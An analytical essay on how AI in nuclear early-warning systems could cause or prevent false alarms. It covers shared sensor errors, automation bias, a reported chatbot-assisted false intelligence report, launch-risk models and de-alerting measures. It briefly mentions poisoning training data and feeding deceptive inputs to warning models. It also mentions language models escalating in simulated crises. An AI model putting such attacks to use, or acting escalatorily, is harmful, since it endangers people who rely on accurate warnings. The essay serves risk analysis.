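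A simulation contains only the causes of error that its designers thought of, and most of the famous false alarms had causes that nobody had expected. A model trained and tested on simulated attacks could score very well and still fail the first time something unfamiliar happened. Hruby and Miller call this "brittle failure". Rule-based software has a similar problem because it fails under conditions that nobody wrote a rule for.

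An attacker could also feed the software false inputs. Small, deliberate changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a model misclassify it. An attacker with access to the training data can plant errors that stay hidden until the system makes a mistake. The United States and Russia have little reason to fake an attack on each other, because the deceived country might launch, and they have more reason to hide a real one. A third party might have a motive, and Hruby and Miller raise the possibility that one could send fake signals of an incoming attack as a diversion.

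An AI tool's confidence score may not show whether an alert is real. A score of 95 per cent is meaningful only if about 95 per cent of past alerts with that score were real. Engineers can check this for weather forecasts, but for nuclear attacks they have only simulations to check against. The score would then measure how closely an event resembled a simulated attack. It might be high for a false alarm like that of November 1979, which came from simulated data.

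It can also be impossible to tell why a machine-learning system reached its answer. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for "transparent reasoning", but Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI systems transparent enough for early warning did not yet exist. An officer with three minutes would have trouble working through the reasoning even if the software displayed it.

### How one AI model can undo the double check

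Checking for an attack with both satellites and radar works because the two tend to make different mistakes, and the benefit is much larger than it may seem.

Suppose that the warning system examines many suspicious events, and that only 1 in 100,000 is a real attack. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the other cases. These figures are invented, but any rare event gives a similar pattern. If *p* is the share of events that are real attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

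chance = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If two independent sensors must both report an attack to trigger an alarm, *d* becomes *d*² and *f* becomes *f*². The table shows the results for 100 million events, of which 1,000 are real attacks.

| Source of the alarm | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | about 980 | about 100 | about 91% |
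| Two sensors read by one AI model that makes the same errors in both feeds | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |

About 99 in 100 attack reports from a single accurate sensor are false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor removes nearly all of these false alarms. But if one AI model processes both feeds and makes the same error in each, the second report adds no evidence, and the probability of a real attack remains about 1 per cent. Software that treats the two reports as independent would still display that probability as 91 per cent.

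Even a partial overlap in errors makes agreement between the two feeds much weaker evidence of an attack. If only 1 in 100 of a sensor's false alarms also appears in the other feed because of a shared error, the true chance of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 47 per cent. If 1 in 10 does, it falls to about 9 per cent. To be as trustworthy as two independent sensors, a single model with fully shared errors would need a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower than theirs.

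A crisis makes the display even more persuasive. If 1 event in 1,000 during a crisis were a real attack, the display would show a 99.9 per cent chance of attack, but the true chance would be about 50 per cent if all the errors were shared.

A single AI model might misread both satellite and radar data, though not automatically, because satellites measure heat and radars measure reflected radio waves. It might have learned to interpret both from the same flawed simulations. It might also use one feed to interpret the other, so that a false satellite detection led it to treat faint radar noise as a missile. A fault after the data had been combined would affect everything on the screen, as happened at NORAD in November 1979.

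### Whether people would notice

People can overrule a machine, but they may trust it too much or too little. Hruby and Miller describe research in which people at first distrust an AI tool's recommendations, especially those that contradict their experience. Some studies suggest that over time people come to accept the tool's results even against their own expert judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

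Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI tool, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. The bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

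The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot show how often warning officers would make this mistake. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting of it without making them better at spotting errors.

In more recent work on chatbots, researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, similarly found that users spend less and less time checking the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", as Defense One (2026) reported.

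On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the plane as a ballistic missile.

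British investigators found that the software's criteria for radar-homing missiles were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. As in the sensor example, with thousands of friendly flights for every missile, even a tiny error rate would lead to some mistakes. The nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft make 11 engagements, so nearly a fifth of the engagements hit friendly aircraft.

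Patriot used rules rather than machine learning, so choosing predictable software does not remove the problem. The crew that shot down the Tornado was also in a similar position to a president facing a false warning, because waiting seemed to mean losing the chance to respond.

### The Chinese ship in spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and a chatbot had helped to produce it, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

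An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

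All four of CNN's sources said US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that "officials dug deeper into the report" just before the planned operation. They found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. By this account, neither the analyst nor an automatic check caught the error. It is unclear whether the officials looked again as a matter of routine or by luck, and this makes a large difference to how often such errors would get through.

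CNN's sources are anonymous, and it got no response from the Pentagon. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war", but CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, though China might have responded only with a protest. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

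This case shows how AI can hide the weakness of a report from the people who act on it, though it was not a nuclear false alarm, because nobody thought that missiles were on their way. Commanders received one document in the usual format, with no sign that its central finding came from a chatbot. The military also has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, according to CNN. The officials who looked at the report again had enough time to find the problem, but in a nuclear warning they would have had a few minutes.

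### AI as a check on false alarms

AI could also have helped in several past cases. Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings, which could show that a warning comes from faulty equipment rather than an attack. Software could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches from the same place. A signature caused by sunlight on clouds, as in September 1983, might not match.

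The shortage of data matters less for recognising harmless events than for recognising attacks. Warning systems collect data on harmless events every day, including test launches, falling rocket bodies and other heat sources, so a machine-learning system could learn from thousands of real examples. This is a reason to trust AI more when it recognises a familiar harmless event than when it reports an attack.

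Better software could make alarms much more reliable. In the example above, suppose it cut each sensor's false-alarm rate by a factor of ten, missed no more real attacks than before, and kept the two sensors' errors independent. The chance that an alarm from one sensor was real would rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and the chance that an alarm from both was real would rise from 91 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Both sensors would also give a false alarm together only a hundredth as often.

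Some of these checks do not need machine learning. In June 1980, a simple program could have compared the number of missiles on the screens with the number the sensors had detected. Such a check can also fail, as the one NORAD installed did. AI would have been of limited use in 1995 if Norway's notice of the rocket launch had never reached the database the software searched.

More ambitiously, AI could help officers find reasons to doubt an alarm. A tool could list every innocent explanation that fits the data, show which sensors had detected nothing, and describe what evidence should arrive in the next few minutes if the attack were real. Unlike officers, it would not be affected by fatigue or career concerns. Nobody has shown that such a tool would work under real conditions, and language models have sometimes escalated in simulated crises.

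Automation bias would then make officers more likely to accept that an alarm was false. But they might also dismiss a real attack because the software had found a harmless explanation for it. Military planners also worry about missing an attack, and Hruby and Miller cite studies that find this concern among Chinese planners. Anyone who sets the software's threshold has to choose between the two errors. A country that expects to lose its missiles unless it launches them at once will be less willing to let software dismiss a warning.

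## How much does more time reduce the chance of a mistaken launch?

A little more decision time makes a mistaken launch much less likely if officers can usually disprove a false alarm within a few minutes, but it helps far less if AI makes errors harder to diagnose. By contrast, waiting until the missiles should have landed exposes any false report of missiles in flight, however convincing the report was.

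### A model of alarms and deadlines

A false alarm leads to a launch only if nobody disproves it before the leader's time runs out and the leader then orders a launch. For small risks, the yearly chance is about

chance = *L* × *q* × P(*T* > *D*)

*L* is the number of serious false alarms a year. *T* is how many minutes officers take to disprove one, and *D* is the leader's decision time. P(*T* > *D*) is the share of alarms that officers have not disproved by the deadline, and *q* is the chance that the leader orders a launch if the alarm is still unresolved.

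Some alarms take much longer to disprove than others. A common assumption is that *T* follows an exponential distribution, which means that officers who haven't yet found the error are as likely to find it in the next minute as they were in any earlier one. If they take *m* minutes on average, the unresolved share is e^(−*D*/*m*). The table uses two illustrative averages.

| Average time to disprove an alarm | Unresolved at 10 minutes | At 17 minutes | At 30 minutes |
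|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3.6% | 0.35% | 0.005% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 18% | 5% |

Three minutes is close to the time American officers took to recognize a false alarm in June 1980. Ten minutes is a guess at how long it might take to recognize one caused by AI if AI errors were harder to diagnose.

Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year, and a leader facing an unresolved one orders a launch one time in ten. With ten minutes to decide, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.7 per cent a year if diagnosis is fast and 7 per cent if it is slow. With 30 minutes, the yearly chance falls to about one in 100,000 if diagnosis is fast and 1 per cent if it is slow. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has data on *q*, the chance that a leader would order a launch during an unresolved alarm.

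AI could worsen the other three inputs by producing more alarms, making them harder to disprove, and making leaders readier to believe them. More alarms would be the easiest of these to offset with time. Cancelling a tenfold rise in alarms takes about seven extra minutes of decision time if diagnosis takes three minutes on average, and 23 extra minutes if it takes ten.

Slower diagnosis is more serious. If the average diagnosis time rose from three minutes to ten, the time the leader would need to keep the unresolved share at 3.6 per cent would rise from ten minutes to 33, which is longer than the flight of an ICBM.

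The physicist Max Tegmark points out in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that leaders can ask a human analyst how he or she reached a conclusion and then challenge the logic and the data. A misunderstanding might be harder to clear up in time with a fully computerised system, which is a reason to expect slower diagnosis of false alarms.

AI could also speed up diagnosis. A tool that cut the average diagnosis time from three minutes to two would reduce the share of alarms still unresolved after ten minutes from 3.6 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Without the tool, the same reduction would require five more minutes of decision time.

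The exponential assumption may understate how many false alarms remain unresolved after a long wait. Suppose that 95 per cent of false alarms take three minutes on average to disprove, but the other 5 per cent come from an error in every data feed and take an hour on average. About 8 per cent of all false alarms would be unresolved at ten minutes, and 3 per cent at 30 minutes. Under a single exponential distribution with the same overall average of about six minutes, only 0.6 per cent would be unresolved at 30 minutes. A few errors that take very long to disprove can therefore account for most of the remaining risk, and a modest amount of extra time would do little to reduce it.

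### Missiles that do not exist do not arrive

A report of missiles in flight includes a prediction of when they will land. If nothing has exploded some minutes after that time, the report was almost certainly false. Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, made this point in her 1985 master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. If the system predicts an impact in ten minutes and officials have already spent 15 minutes deciding, she concludes that there was probably no launch.

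In the model, the unresolved share falls to zero once the leader has waited for the flight time plus a few minutes to check for explosions. This is true however long officers would otherwise have needed to find the fault, and whether the cause was sunlight on clouds, a bad chip, a hacker or an AI model that misread both the satellite and the radar data.

The strongest argument for ending launch on warning as a protection against AI errors is that, unlike other protections, waiting does not depend on predicting how the software will fail or on officers spotting the failure in time.

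Waiting to see whether missiles land also exposes a false alarm soonest when decision time is shortest. Tegmark gives a flight time of seven to 13 minutes for submarine missiles fired at silos within 2,000 kilometres of the sea. That might leave a leader no time to think before launching on warning, but waiting would show within about a quarter of an hour whether the missiles were real.

The Soviet Union planned to wait in this way. According to Podvig, its leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. In the early 1980s, it began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but its procedure still relied on detecting explosions first. Waiting for explosions required a huge programme to strengthen its forces, so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit the neighbouring silos.

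The argument depends on two conditions. The first is that reports of explosions must not come through the same faulty system as the warning. The United States has separate satellite sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, but Hayes found that a single Strategic Command office controls the design and procedures for both missile-warning and explosion data. If that office approved one AI tool for both, the tool could report an imaginary attack and then confirm it. Something similar happened in June 1980, when the Pentagon's screen falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

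Explosions are easier to check than launches, though. An officer can telephone a base that has supposedly been destroyed. A false report of hundreds of explosions would be very hard to believe after a few such calls. A false report of one explosion in a remote place would take longer to disprove but would put less pressure on a leader to respond at once.

The second condition is that leaders wait. If launch on warning remains in the war plan, a leader who intends to wait may change their mind at any point before the missiles are due. New launch reports, each with its own predicted time of impact, could also arrive as the impact times in earlier reports passed. To keep waiting, a leader would have to trust that enough weapons, and enough of the command system, would survive a real attack.

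Even leaders who do wait cannot expose a false strategic warning this way.

### Faster software or a different posture

Marsh's timetable shows that AI in the warning system could give leaders little extra time, although its supporters often cite extra time as a benefit. The times are in minutes after launch, and the equipment she describes is from 1985.

| Step | Minutes after launch |
|---|---|
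| Satellite detects the missile | 2 |
| Computers and staff evaluate the signal | 2.5 |
| Radar confirms it | 5.5–9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6–10 |

She estimated that this left the president 14 to 21 minutes for a land-based missile and zero to three minutes for one launched from a submarine, after setting aside the final three to six minutes to send and carry out a launch order.

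Software could speed up the first evaluation and the commander's assessment, which take half a minute each. It might also replace the final conference, which takes about a minute. The earlier conferences overlap with the wait for radar, so shortening them would save little. So even instant software would save only about two minutes. The three to seven minutes before radar confirms the missile depend on its flight path, so software can't shorten them.

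Two extra minutes would halve the share of false alarms left unresolved if diagnosis takes three minutes on average, but would cut it by less than a fifth if diagnosis takes ten. A tool that saved two minutes of processing but made errors much harder to diagnose would therefore increase the risk.

A president could gain more time by acting before radar had confirmed the attack. Alarms serious enough to bring in senior officers had occurred about once a year, so Marsh calculated that a president who launched in response to each one would start a war within about a year. If a mistaken launch required both kinds of sensor to give a false alarm at the same time, she calculated that the average wait for one would be 19,467 years or more.

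That second figure assumes that the sensors fail independently. If a shared AI model caused one in 100 of those yearly alarms to appear on both sensors, a double false alarm would occur about once a century.

Changing the posture also adds few minutes, at least at first. But a president who lets the deadline for a prompt launch pass learns about seven minutes later whether the attack is real. After that, submarines and other surviving forces can still retaliate hours or days later, so the president no longer has a reason to decide at once.

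### Published estimates of the risk

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps from warning to launch using NORAD's false-alarm figures. They concluded that under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

The simple model gives a similar figure. NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days. If 3.6 per cent of such alarms were still unresolved after ten minutes, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis would be 53 per cent. A launch would also require a leader to act on it.

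Marsh criticised an earlier model by two of the same researchers, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. She also objected to its assumption that an alarm not resolved in time would automatically lead to retaliation, which in the terms used here sets *q* at 100 per cent. She thought that more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for calling conferences explained much of the rise in the number of conferences.

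Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built the most detailed model, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. It covers launches by the United States or Russia when one mistakenly believes the other has attacked. They mapped the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch, gave each input a range of values, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

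They assumed that officers take between one and six minutes on average to resolve an alarm, most likely 3.5. They based both this estimate and their decision times on work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. The table shows the most likely decision times and the share of alarms that would still be unresolved at each if the average were 3.5 minutes.

| Apparent attack | Decision time if two kinds of sensor must agree | Unresolved | Decision time if one is enough | Unresolved |
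|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the US | 15 minutes | 1% | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Submarine missiles at the US | 0 | 100% | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 11 minutes | 4% | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Most of the danger from unresolved alarms therefore comes from apparent submarine attacks. Barrett and colleagues tested what would happen if both countries kept their submarines so far away that submarine missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. Their main results are below. "Median" means half the runs gave a lower figure and half a higher one.

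| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Launches possible at any time | Launches possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range covering 90% of runs | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both countries move their submarines back | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Longer decision times cut the median by two-thirds in the first case and by nine-tenths in the second. The first reduction is smaller because decision time affects only some of the launches in the model. The model has no deadline for peacetime launches, whose risk depends on how often officers pass a false alarm up to the leader and how often the leader then launches.

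They also tested Podvig's proposal to take forces off alert part of the time without letting the other side detect when. If both countries kept their forces off alert half the time, the risk fell by about half. This follows from their assumption that a country never launches on a false alarm while its forces are off alert.

The ranges are wide because several important inputs are guesses. Barrett and colleagues assume that the chance a leader would launch during a crisis could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, with every value equally likely. Their peacetime figure is based on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which they treated as an alarm that led a leader to consider launching. If no leader considered launching, as Podvig suspects, their method would raise the average peacetime chance from a third to a half, because the case would no longer count as an example of a leader deciding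 not to launch.

Barrett and colleagues take their alarm rates from American data for 1977 to 1983 and assume that Russia's system behaves much like the American one. They acknowledge that the exponential distribution of resolution times is also an assumption. They advise giving more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to the individual numbers.

The absence of a mistaken launch so far rules out only the highest estimates of the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a yearly risk above 8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 37 years without a mistaken launch from 1975 to 2012. Extending the calculation to 2026 lowers this limit to about 6 per cent, which is still well above their average estimate.

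Other estimates cover nuclear war from any cause. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayesian statistics to put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or at least 1 per cent a year if spread evenly. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that the risk was like playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before the full-scale war in Ukraine and once a year during it. With a six-chamber gun, that is about 1 per cent a year before the war and 17 per cent during it.

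Several of these estimates are around 1 per cent a year, but they don't confirm one another. Barrett and colleagues took their figures for how often crises occur from Hellman's work, and all the researchers were interpreting a small number of frightening events.

No published model seems to include AI tools in these calculations, but the existing ones can still show where AI would matter. For example, according to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave equal weight in a crisis to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two could justify high confidence that an attack was under way. Under such a rule, a mistaken intelligence assessment written with AI and one false sensor alarm could together produce a high-confidence warning, even if the other sensor had detected nothing.

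### Whether leaders would use the time well

The model assumes that extra minutes give people a chance to find the error and that leaders then accept the correction. There is little direct evidence about how leaders would behave. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that everyone is just a theorist on nuclear warfighting.

Marsh doubled her estimate of the time needed to carry out a launch order, from three minutes to six, to allow for shock, confusion and denial. She based this on her own judgement, not an experiment. If stress slows people this much, they would lose some of the extra decision time before using it to check the warning.

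AI could make leaders use the remaining time less well. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think that well-designed automation could give leaders more time in a crisis, but they warn of automation bias if people cannot see how the system works. A leader with that bias who spent ten more minutes looking at the same mistaken display would become more certain of the warning, although it would be no more accurate.

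More time lets more people join the conference, which could make a mistaken launch less likely or more likely. One of them may have separate information or ask an awkward question. But if they are all looking at the same AI assessment, their agreement adds no evidence and may make it harder for anyone to object. Extra time helps most when people use it to get data that the AI tool has not processed.

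Procedures can also keep running after people know that an alarm is false, as happened with the airborne command post in June 1980. Extra time would have helped little if that procedure had been a launch.

In the model, more time reduces the chance of a mistaken launch unless it makes a leader's judgement much worse. If officers disprove alarms in three minutes on average, extending decision time from 10 to 17 minutes cuts the share of alarms left unresolved by a factor of ten. To cancel this out, the chance that a leader launches on an unresolved alarm would have to rise tenfold, say from 5 per cent to 50 per cent. Seven more minutes of stress seem unlikely to cause such a rise.

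If diagnosis takes ten minutes on average, the same extension only halves the unresolved share. A rise from 5 per cent to 10 per cent would then cancel the benefit, and that is much easier to imagine in a frightened group. So if AI errors are slow to diagnose, adding a little decision time gives only weak protection. Waiting for explosions is more robust, because leaders would not have to work out why the software had reported an attack. They would only have to wait until the missiles were due and then find out whether anything had been hit.

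## Which measures would lengthen decision time?

The simplest way to rule out launching silo missiles on warning is to open a safety switch in every silo, so that no missile can fire until a crew visits its silo. Milder measures change only plans or procedures, which a president could set aside during an alarm. Stronger ones, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, take longer to reverse but cost more and are harder to arrange safely.

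Most of these measures remove the deadline rather than lengthen decision time, because they make it impossible to launch before the incoming warheads land. A president can then wait for the facts. A short delay in launching would do harm, because it would reduce the time left to decide. By the estimate given earlier, a president has about 15 minutes to decide when ICBMs are approaching. If missiles took ten minutes longer to launch and the war plan stayed the same, only five of those minutes would be left. If the delay were longer than 15 minutes, a launch order could no longer save the missiles, so the president would have no reason to hurry.

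### Changing plans and procedures

The mildest measure is to delete launch on warning from the war plans and stop rehearsing it. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair estimated that the armed forces would need many days to return to their old procedures. The missiles would stay ready, however, and a president could still order a launch. The change would still help, because officers would no longer drill for a quick launch or present one as the expected response. Other states would have trouble confirming that the change had been made.

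The 1994 detargeting agreement had almost no practical effect. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean instead of at each other's countries. But commanders could reload the real targets within seconds, according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). US Strategic Command estimated that this would take minutes. It accepted detargeting as "an easy-to-reverse action with significant political potential" and no effect on war-fighting, in a document quoted in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012).

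An American missile launched by accident would fall in the sea, but a Russian one might hit its main wartime target, because it would automatically switch back to that target if none was programmed. Removing the wartime targets gave neither country any protection against a mistaken order, since the crews would load the real targets before firing. Blair later proposed removing them in a way that would take many hours to undo.

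A government could also require a fixed delay between a launch order and the launch. Britain has done something similar since 1998 by keeping its patrolling submarine at a "notice to fire" measured in days, compared with a few minutes during the Cold War.

A delay protects less if anyone can waive it. A president with that power might use it during a frightening alarm. A time lock built into each missile would be harder to bypass, but the president would need to be able to cancel the launch order before the delay ended, or the lock would only postpone a mistaken launch.

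### Disabling missiles in their silos

Every American silo has a safety switch that protects maintenance workers. Once a worker turns a key and pulls out a locking pin, a launch command cannot ignite the missile's first-stage motor. Launch officers several miles away can still monitor the missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) recommends using these switches because doing so needs no new equipment. The switch blocks all outside launch signals, so it would also stop one sent by faulty software or an intruder.

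To put a missile back on alert, two maintenance workers and two guards have to travel to its silo. Estimates of how long this would take for the whole force vary:

- Strategic Command said in 1994 that changing the status of 580 missiles would take about four days.
- In 1991, crews opened the switches on 450 missiles in no more than two days.
- Blair estimated about half a day to put 450 missiles back on alert, with two teams for every ten missiles.

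Blair allowed an hour for preparation and travel, an hour and a half at each silo, and nine minutes to reach the next one. Teams would spend most of their time at each silo waiting for a security plug in the entrance to open. The first missiles would be ready after two and a half hours, which is two hours too late to escape an ICBM attack. Each team would finish its five silos in about nine hours. Today's 400 missiles would require 80 teams, or 320 people, working at once.

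Other countries could only partly check the switches. An inspector could see that a switch was open but could not know whether it was still open the next day. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, suggests sensors on silo lids to detect large-scale work on the missiles. The sensors would probably miss a crew resetting the switch, because crews reach it through a separate hatch.

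Russian experts were considering several other methods in 1997. One was to immobilise the Russian silo lids, which are so heavy that only a large crane could lift them without the device that supplies high-pressure gas to the hinge. Another was to remove the battery that runs the guidance system in flight. A third was to replace the nose cones with flat covers, which would shelter the warheads but prevent the missiles from flying. Karas mentions a cruder idea, which is to pile rocks on the lids so that crews would need a bulldozer to clear them.

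Karas expects that disabling missile parts would delay a launch by hours or at most days. Satellites could photograph rocks piled on a silo lid but could not show whether the rocks were real. Inspectors could check a sample of missiles, but without detailed design information they could not be sure that a missing part had no backup. Crews would also have to clear a blocked lid every time a missile needed maintenance. These methods prevent a mistaken launch no better than the safety switch does. Their main advantage is that other countries are more likely to notice the cranes and bulldozers needed to reverse them than workers using keys to reset the switches.

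### Storing warheads apart from missiles

Removing the warheads creates a much longer delay. Karas estimates that rearming one missile would take hours to days, and rearming tens or hundreds would take weeks to months. Blair thought the United States would need years to rearm all its silo missiles because it had too few transport vehicles, workshops and trained crews.

Other countries can also check this measure more easily. Under START I, the arms reduction treaty signed in 1991, inspectors visited samples of missiles to count their warheads and could have confirmed in the same way that a missile had none. That treaty has expired, so the two countries would need a new agreement.

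Warheads stored in a few central depots are easy to guard and count, but an enemy that had secretly kept a handful of weapons ready could destroy them all. Keeping the warheads moving on trucks would make them harder to hit but easier to steal.

Blair proposed first separating the warheads from their missiles but keeping them dispersed. The United States would keep 225 missiles in their silos and put the warheads in 225 neighbouring silos. Submarines would carry missiles and warheads in separate tubes. Reattaching the warheads would take days to weeks. The warheads would move to depots only after inspectors could account for every one and all five officially recognised nuclear powers had joined.

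Cost is another obstacle. A Russian analyst quoted by Karas complained that each storage site would cost several million dollars and that every missile would need an electronic dummy warhead so crews could monitor its condition. Karas was not fully persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to deactivate many of the same missiles before scrapping them.

### Submarines and mobile missiles

With the silo missiles disabled, a president would be under less pressure to hurry, but a mistaken order to the submarines would still work.

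Keeping submarines at lower readiness would prevent a prompt launch. In 1997 about half of the American submarines at sea were travelling to their launch stations, and their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare to fire. Blair and colleagues proposed leaving most submarines in that state. Crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board. Blair later suggested that submarines go on patrol without electronic devices called inverters on their launch tubes, which would add about 24 hours. Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine, so Russia would need other methods. No country could tell whether another had taken any of these steps.

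Keeping submarines out of range mainly gives the other side more time to decide, which greatly reduced the risk in the model by Barrett and colleagues. Karas suggests keeping American submarines at least a day's travel out of range of Russia. Russia could check by asking a particular submarine to surface within a few hours and flying observers to it. The observers would report its position only after it had had time to hide again. Russia could not easily keep its own submarines out of range, because it has few on patrol, keeps them close to home and arms them with long-range missiles.

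Russia also has missiles on trucks, which can fire through the sliding roofs of their garages. Blocking the roofs or disabling the launchers would delay a launch by some hours. Karas advises keeping the trucks able to drive away, since they are easy targets in their garages.

### Retiring silo missiles

The most drastic measure is to get rid of the weapons that create the use-or-lose problem. In 2012 Global Zero proposed scrapping all American land-based missiles and keeping 900 warheads (*Overhaul US and Russian nuclear forces, says report*, Physics Today, 2012). In its reply to the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review, Global Zero proposed taking the Minuteman missiles off alert, phasing them out over ten years, and requiring submarines to take 24 to 72 hours to prepare a launch. The submarine delay is needed too, because a president who had only submarines could still launch their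 missiles on a false warning.

### The measures compared

The times for detargeting, switches, parts, warheads and submarines come from the estimates above. The other entries are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Time to reverse | Who could reverse it | Could another state check? | Stops a mistaken order? | Stops an accidental or unauthorised launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
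| Detargeting | Seconds to minutes | Launch crews | No | No | No, though an American missile might fall in the sea |
| No launch on warning in plans or drills | Minutes in an emergency; days to restore the old procedures | The president | Hardly | Makes it less likely | No |
| Required delay of more than 15 minutes | Minutes if it is only a rule | The president, or whoever controls the lock | Hardly | Only if nobody can waive it and the president can cancel the order | Only if built into the missile |
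| Open safety switches | 2.5 hours for the first missiles; 9 hours to 4 days for all | Teams at every silo | Partly | Yes, for silo missiles | Yes, for silo missiles |
| Blocked lids or missing parts | Hours to days | Crews with heavy equipment or spare parts | Partly | Yes, for those missiles | Yes, for those missiles |
| Warheads stored apart | Hours to days for one missile; weeks to years for the force | Specialist crews with transport | Yes, with inspections | Yes | Yes, but theft becomes a concern |
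| Submarines at lower readiness | 18 to 72 hours | The submarine's crew | No | Yes, for those submarines | Largely |
| Submarines out of range | A day or more | The submarine's crew | With difficulty | Delays an attack and gives the other side more time | No, but the missile would fall short |
| Retired silo missiles | Years | Government and industry | Yes | Removes the pressure, but submarines could still fire | Yes, for silo missiles |

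### The stand-downs of 1991

The two superpowers took thousands of weapons off alert in the autumn of 1991, with no treaty and hardly any negotiation. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush ordered the bombers to stand down and ended the alert for 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. Blair and colleagues write that these steps took only a few days.

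About a week later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines to be deactivated. He promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness and confined rail-based missiles to their bases. In the following months, both countries moved many thousands of shorter-range weapons into storage.

These steps showed that large forces can come off alert quickly when leaders want them to. They are weaker evidence that military planners would accept de-alerting weapons they intend to keep, because the American missiles involved were already due for elimination under START I. The bombers are a better precedent, since they stayed in service. The stand-downs also left launch on warning in place. In 1997, according to Blair and colleagues, the two countries could still fire more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour.

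### The main proposals

Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to go first, hoping Russia would follow as it had in 1991. The president would open the safety switches on about 500 Minuteman III missiles and remove the warheads from the 50 larger MX missiles. Eight submarines would lose their warheads, and the others would carry half as many on each missile. All submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare a launch. The United States would still have six submarines hidden at sea with up to 576 warheads.

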